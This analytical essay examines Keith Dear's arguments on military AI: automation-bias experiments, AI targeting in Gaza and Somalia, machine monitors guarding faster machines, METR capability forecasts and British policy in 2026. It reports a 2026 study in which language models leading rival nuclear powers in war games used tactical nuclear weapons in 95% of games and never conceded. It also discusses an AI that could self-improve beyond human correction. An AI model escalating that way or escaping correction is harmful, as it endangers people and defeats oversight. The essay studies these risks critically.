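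Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most of these ten, they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested. Over-reliance varied with people's background in AI in a pattern that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

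Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

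The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups distrusted good advice more often than they followed bad advice. This is hard to accept. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

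The practice rounds offer firmer support for Dear's worry about human error. With no time limit and a clear view, the cadets identified only 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance, so many of them may have been guessing. The gap in over-reliance between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Another result fits Dear's view that commanders should delegate based on evidence of reliability. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the source was a human or a machine made little difference. The researchers credit military education, but they can't separate its effect from the kind of person West Point admits, or from the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became far more familiar. The cadets were also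 students identifying pictures for a tiny amount of course credit.

According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues also cite, people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So as a machine improves, the person watching it may become worse at catching the mistakes that remain. A force that keeps a human on the loop as a safeguard could pass Dear's test while weakening that safeguard.

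Rejecting correct machine advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Dear had this sort of case in mind when he told the peers that information overload often causes the worst ethical failures in combat.

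His critics cite Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which anonymous Israeli sources described using AI to list possible targets. One source said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The reports put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Dear had told the peers that commanders usually confirm that a subordinate keeps within limits "nine times out of 10". He probably meant this as a figure of speech, but taken literally it would also allow a 10% failure rate, so the value of such a test depends on the pass mark a force sets.

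The facts about Lavender remain in dispute. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. On either account, senior officers set the terms on which their staff used the machine, and an experiment on individuals cannot capture that. Analysts can blame the machine for a mistake if they followed its advice, but take the blame themselves if they overrode it.

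Armies have strong reasons to keep cutting the time for checks. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed 20 people to match the output of a cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cuts the staff time per target to about a hundredth. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, recommends mandatory overrides, tools that help users judge how far to trust a system, and training for particular settings, but an override does little for an analyst who has no time to use it.

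The evidence therefore supports both Dear's worry and his critics'. People identify targets badly without help, and they sometimes make avoidable mistakes by following a machine's advice.

### Machines guarding machines

Dear proposed having other machines supervise those that act faster than people can think, a problem that better training for human supervisors cannot solve. When the chairman of the Lords committee asked whether AI would speed up escalation, Dear compared war with automated trading, in which computers trade within 0.004 seconds. He said that machines, working at a similar speed, also run the "speed bump" that protects markets.

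Dear referred to an article in *Nature* called "Physics in Finance", which he dated to 2019, but he was probably thinking of a 2015 commentary by the physicist Mark Buchanan. Buchanan was much less reassuring. According to *Physicist warns of problems with speeding up financial markets* (2015), he expected faster trading to cause more crashes, and perhaps a catastrophic one, unless researchers studied these markets and built in safeguards.

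Dear also treated speed bumps and circuit breakers as the same safeguard. A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders, mainly to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A circuit breaker halts trading after a violent price movement. Both work because an exchange stands between buyers and sellers and can impose its rules on all of them. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

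Dear's other example was a paper that Anthropic published in December 2022. Its researchers had one AI model judge another's answers against written principles, then used those judgements to train the second model. This method shapes a system before use, whereas Dear was predicting a guard that catches mistakes in the middle of a battle, which is harder. Such a guard helps most when it fails in different cases from the system it watches. If a weapon makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 engagements and an independent guard misses one error in 100, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 engagements. If both have learned from the same data and share the same blind spot, the rate could remain one in 1,000.

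Dear expected the number of military "flash crashes" to stay "broadly flat" with these guards in place, but he offered no figures. As armed forces automate more encounters, the accident rate per encounter would have to keep falling for the total to stay flat.

He then conceded the comparison's main weakness. A one-millisecond delay reportedly costs a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Regulators can impose that cost on every firm, but "you cannot do that in war". A country that slows its own weapons cannot be sure its enemy will do the same, and Dear called the choice "profoundly difficult".

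Extra speed may not give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues consider AI that detects nuclear launches, which leave less than 30 minutes before a missile arrives. The AI might save time by processing sensor data faster, but someone has to check its answer because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. That check may use up all the time saved. Removing it would save time but give up the protection against false alarms that Stanislav Petrov provided in 1983.

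### War games with machines on both sides

Payne responded to Dear's forecast by citing a RAND war game between teams of humans and machines, probably the one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. Payne said that the sides escalated quickly because neither knew how much the other had handed over to automatic decision-makers, and each felt it had to strike first. On his account, fear of the other side's machines caused the escalation, so a safeguard that watches for malfunctions in one's own machines would not have prevented it. A single tabletop exercise can't show how often this would happen, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

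Payne also told the peers that researchers understood much better how people think about deterrence than how machines do. In a 2026 study, he tried to learn more about how machines reason about it. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

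At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

The study also tested accidents, the subject of Dear's forecast. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. A machine guard might stop the initial error, but if it doesn't, a second machine has to interpret that error.

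Payne acknowledges that the games were artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Each game had to produce a winner, and in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, which rewards aggression. Jensen and colleagues found much less aggression when they asked models for one-off advice on 76 crisis scenarios with no opponent. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers, and nearly all of those were threats. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models alone does not explain the difference.

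Neither study put people through the same scenarios, so neither provides the human baseline that Dear's test requires. A 2024 war game about a US-China crisis did include national-security experts. Payne reports that the language models, now several generations old, were significantly more aggressive than the humans.

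## Faster AI progress, uncrewed forces and what is left to humans

By 2026 Dear was spending less time on how to test machines and more on how soon they would pass the tests. On 3 February he gave evidence at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), alongside Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, and the military historian Sir Hew Strachan. He told the committee that competition between states was being driven by fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI that outperforms most or perhaps all humans at every kind of thinking. He argued that weapons, tactics and strategies are products of intelligence, so whoever has the smartest model will have a large advantage in all three.

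He made some of his evidence sound stronger than it was. He said that *Nature* had claimed that morning that AGI already existed, but the claim came from outside academics in an opinion article the journal had published. He also said that a memorandum from President Biden's White House had a clause for nationalising any company that reached AGI, but the published text has no such clause. In 2025 he had been less sure, telling The NeuralPod, a podcast run by an AI recruitment agency, that the memorandum strongly implied this and might say so explicitly.

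### A working year by 2029

Dear told MPs that AI's ability to carry out tasks unaided had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling every four. He said models could do tasks that take a person 30 seconds in 2023 and an hour in 2025, and would manage tasks that take a full working year by 2029. He argued that anyone who thinks Britain will still need crewed or partly crewed systems in 2030 is therefore making "a fairly large bet against AI progress".

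The arithmetic works if the faster doubling rate lasts. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, so going from one hour to a working year takes 11 doublings. That takes 44 months if each doubling takes four months, or 77 months if each takes seven. Models reached roughly one hour in February 2025, so they would reach a working year in October 2028 at the faster rate or July 2031 at the slower one. With any doubling time up to about five months, they would reach that point before the end of 2029. Knighton (2026), the head of the armed forces, used much the same trend in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, quoting a doubling time of four or five months for cyber tasks.

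The trend comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run models on the same tasks and record how often the models succeed. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The 50% is a success rate, though Dear's description of completing tasks "to 50% of what a human would do" makes it sound like a measure of quality.

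In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That was about five times the horizon of Anthropic's best model nine months earlier, which fits a doubling every four months. At an 80% success rate, however, the horizon was only 27 minutes. In the month Dear gave evidence, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR's tests contained too few tasks that long.

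METR fits a curve to its results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *b* is about 0.58. Suppose a model in 2029 has the 2,000-hour horizon that Dear expects and a curve of the same shape. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 190 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 45 minutes. This stretches the curve far beyond anything METR has measured, and later models may be steadier. But a weapon needs much better than even odds, and a long horizon does not guarantee them.

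Task length is also the wrong measure for many military decisions. A soldier takes seconds to tell a tank from a tractor, and a machine might do that very well or very badly, however long the software tasks it can complete. Only a direct comparison of human and machine error rates, as Dear proposed in 2023, would show which is more accurate.

Dear expected MPs to object that he was mostly talking about coding, and said he also meant scientific reasoning, maths, robotics, self-driving and the use of computers. METR compared several such fields in July 2025 and found fast growth in most of them. Self-driving, the field closest to what the crew of an armoured vehicle does, had improved much more slowly, at less than one doubling a year.

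### Betting on uncrewed forces

Dear backed his forecast with a list of things that sceptics had said AI would never do, such as winning at chess, Go and poker. He said judgement and the control of vehicles would be next. His list leaves out predictions about AI that proved too optimistic. Several carmakers, for example, promised driverless cars by about 2020, and Dear was still longing for them on The NeuralPod in 2025.

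Dear told MPs that Congress had once required half of American frontline capabilities to be fully autonomous by 2015, and he wanted Britain's planned defence readiness bill to set a percentage too. The law Congress passed in 2000 set goals for remotely controlled machines rather than autonomous ones. They were to make up one-third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The US Army fell far short of the goal for vehicles. Dear believes the mandate drove the development of most of the systems that exist today. That may justify setting ambitious targets, but it is poor support for planning as though they will be met.

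The difference between remote control and autonomy matters to Dear's wider argument. A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard, but a person still decides when it fires, so armed forces could give up crewed vehicles without authorising machines to kill. Jamming makes this harder, because a drone that loses its link to the operator must either act alone or stop.

Dear's practical advice was more cautious than his talk of bets. Mike Martin, an MP on the committee, asked whether it was mad to spend decades building huge crewed submarines. Dear praised Atlantic Bastion, a Royal Navy programme for large numbers of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose, and said the other services had no equivalent. He wanted 10% of the defence budget to go on new technologies so that Britain would be ready if the older systems became obsolete. He said he was not arguing that they would, and he did not tell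 the navy to abandon its submarines.

Strachan warned the committee that old trends in war continue alongside new ones, and that people tend to be led by the new technology. Ukraine has built its defence around drones, yet he thought it was suffering badly from its failure to organise conscription properly. He also said that Britain had no idea how it would replace soldiers at the rate Ukraine loses them. Even if Dear's forecast is right, it would resolve this problem only if machines could do most of what those soldiers do, and the war in Ukraine has not shown that they can.

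Martin then described a defence industry without people, in which AI studies an enemy's systems, designs a weapon to counter them, has it 3D printed and runs it from the cloud. Dear agreed that this could happen but said many in defence would think it absurd. He complained of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" across government and asked sceptics to name in advance the evidence that would change their minds. The committee could turn their answers into benchmarks.

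This is a good proposal, and it follows from his demand in 2019 that commanders write down their predictions, but he did not apply it to his own forecast. The doubling time would be an obvious benchmark, because if it lengthens well beyond five months, AI will not be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year by 2029.

### What Dear leaves to humans

Dear did not repeat his error-rate test to the MPs or discuss who should authorise lethal force. He was clearer on The NeuralPod, where he said people should measure both the human and the machine rather than always trust the machine. Using driverless cars as his example, he said the question was whether they would make fewer errors than people, and "in which direction". Someone would also have to decide how many casualties to accept, since a car that stops whenever anyone steps in front of it can't go anywhere.

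That partly fills a gap in his 2023 rule, which left open how to trade one kind of error against the other. People would choose the balance and the machine would work within it.

People would also choose the goal. Cassi asks its customers to define an outcome precisely enough that someone can later tell whether it happened. Dear traced the idea to a paper he wrote in 2011 about the campaign to capture or kill Taliban leaders, in which he had been involved. He wanted to know what the campaign was trying to achieve and how anyone would know if it had succeeded. A low error rate wouldn't show that the campaign had succeeded, because a force might identify every Taliban commander correctly and harm no civilians, but the insurgency might promote replacements.

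But Dear expects this division of labour to be temporary. He said that humans at the top would choose goals and allocate resources "for a while", and that Cassi could show customers when to move to "machine only decision making". A leader could still overrule the forecast, though Cassi would record whether the leader or the forecast was right. Cassi is his own product, so he had a commercial reason to predict that customers would need it.

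Two other appearances suggest a larger role for people, but the published summaries are too brief to show how large. Defense & Aerospace Report's summary of its October interview, *Cassi CEO Dr. Keith Dear* (2025), lists the "importance of human control over autonomous weapons" as a topic but does not give his view. He might have meant approval of each shot, or only limits a commander sets before launch. According to the one-sentence summary in StrategicRISK's *Airmic 2026* (2026), he told a conference of risk managers to identify the human judgement, choices and trade-offs that machines cannot replace.

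In the same year, he told MPs that judgement would be among the next human advantages to disappear. The two statements are compatible if he thinks machines will predict consequences better than people, while people still decide which consequences they want. Neither summary shows him withdrawing his claim that it is unethical to withhold authority from a machine that makes fewer errors than people, and he repeated the reasoning behind that claim on The NeuralPod.

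### The caged tiger and the pause letter

Dear is more afraid of intelligence than of weapons. He told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that a tiger is stronger and better armed than a person, but the tiger is in the cage because it is less clever. If people build something cleverer than themselves, they may end up in the tiger's position. He credited the comparison to Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, though he admitted on the Janes podcast that he had been misattributing the argument since reading it.

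A month before the Lords session, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, had organised an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dear said the people behind the letter were right to be concerned but wrong about the remedy, because nobody could have acted on it. On the podcast he asked whether a pause would mean banning statistics. That was unfair, because the letter covered only the largest training runs, which few companies could afford. His better objection was that a country that paused would fall behind those that did not.

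Dear thought safety depended on whether people could learn from failure. If a very capable AI failed badly and people survived to study what happened, governments might find the political will to restrict the technology, but people would have no second chance if the first such AI improved itself faster than anyone could correct it. Two years later, on The NeuralPod, he described the same rapid self-improvement as a reason to compete, because the first company or country to achieve it might leave everyone else permanently behind. He hoped Britain would be among the first. He also wanted more money for research into keeping AI aligned with what people want, and accepted that winning the race would not remove the danger.

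For limited systems, Dear can hold this fear and still urge faster military adoption. A force that tries out software for spotting vehicles will find its faults sooner than one that waits, and such software poses no risk of taking over the world. His fear and his call for speed conflict once AI approaches the general intelligence he expects. The faster an AI can improve itself, the more a country gains by being first, and the less chance anyone has to learn from a mistake. Dear did not say which consideration should take priority. Such a system would also be the only opponent he thinks people might be unable to outwit, and giving it weapons would add to the danger.

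James Black of RAND Europe told the peers that if Britain decided using drone swarms was unethical, it should invest heavily in ways to defeat them. Such defences would not help against a runaway intelligence, but the option weakens the argument that a country must adopt whatever its enemies adopt.

Learning from failure also depends on someone recording the failures. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that the AI caused the increase, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Dear's safeguard depends on such records. Without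 them, the ministry cannot check whether a machine that did well in trials does equally well in war.

### British policy in 2026

The armed forces moved closer to Dear's position on speed during 2026. In his June speech, Knighton announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force that could hire and spend without the usual layers of approval. Its jobs were to combine intelligence from many sources, map enemy use of the electromagnetic spectrum, automate operational planning and enable drone swarms. He complained about how much headquarters had grown, and wanted them to change from people enabled by technology to "technology enabled by people". Dear had made a similar case for intelligence staffs in 2018.

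Knighton relied less than Dear on forecasts. He said he was swayed by the "AI doomsters" and secretly hoped that progress might slow, but that existing tools could transform warfare even if it did. What existing tools can do is a safer basis for buying software now than a prediction about 2029. However, he told his audience that a METR-style chart showed AI taking less time over its tasks, when it shows AI completing longer tasks.

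Knighton kept to the government's position on lethal force, that humans, not machines, are accountable and that human involvement must suit the context. He promised clear human accountability for every decision to use lethal force, which is weaker than promising human approval of every shot. In the same speech he described naval trials of uncrewed vessels that could navigate and make decisions "without any human input". Dear could accept all of this, but he also argues that a lower error rate can oblige a commander to delegate, which Knighton did not say.

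The armed forces minister, Al Carns, went a little further. According to Barrientos, in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, he suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing humans from targeting decisions, while the government still denied any intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Dear's rule applies whenever the machine is better than a soldier, even when there is no emergency, whereas Carns's exception applies when the danger is great enough, even if the machine is worse.

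Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government continued in the same direction, and in October Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that it had doubled down on military AI.

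Later that month Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, a report for the charity Action on Armed Violence, argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. This matters for Dear's test, because if a contractor runs the trials and the Ministry of Defence keeps the results secret, the public has to take it on trust that the machine beat the soldiers. Dear told the MPs that the ministry should have a public dashboard of its spending on new technology. A dashboard of error rates, which he did not ask for, would do more to answer Overton, although publishing them in detail could help an enemy find a weapon's weak points.

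Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly after the ministry awarded contracts for AI targeting that faster decisions would erode human oversight and "inevitably mean more civilian casualties". Dear would reply that this is a claim about error rates, which the ministry should measure. Cole's "inevitably" is too strong, but more strikes can cause more civilian casualties even if the error rate falls.

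### The UN talks

Dear has taken part in UN discussions, though not as a treaty negotiator. He told The NeuralPod that he had attended two meetings of a round table on AI, security and ethics run by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, including one in Beijing in 2025. His Chinese hosts impressed him with their understanding of what AI means for war. He suspected that China could easily call for restraint on AGI because it was concentrating on putting AI into industry and had less to lose from a ban.

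The formal talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its drafts would ban weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets and the area and duration of their use.

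Those limits resemble the ones Dear wants commanders to set before they delegate. He disagrees that a treaty is needed, and told the peers that existing law already covers such weapons. A treaty could still ease his worry that Britain alone would slow its weapons, by making every member state set similar limits.

Negotiators have found it hard even to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Enemark told the Lords that since 2012 the United States has counted as autonomous any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets. Britain used a much narrower definition, under which the system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". A drone that recognises and attacks tanks would be autonomous under the American definition but probably not under the British one, so a ban based on the British wording would not cover it.

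Checking compliance would be harder still. Payne told the same committee that he was a "slight arms control sceptic" about AI, because developing it requires no uranium plants that inspectors could find, and because states that expect a large advantage have a strong incentive to cheat. Black pointed out that a state can also change the rules its weapons follow at any time. It could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement the same day.
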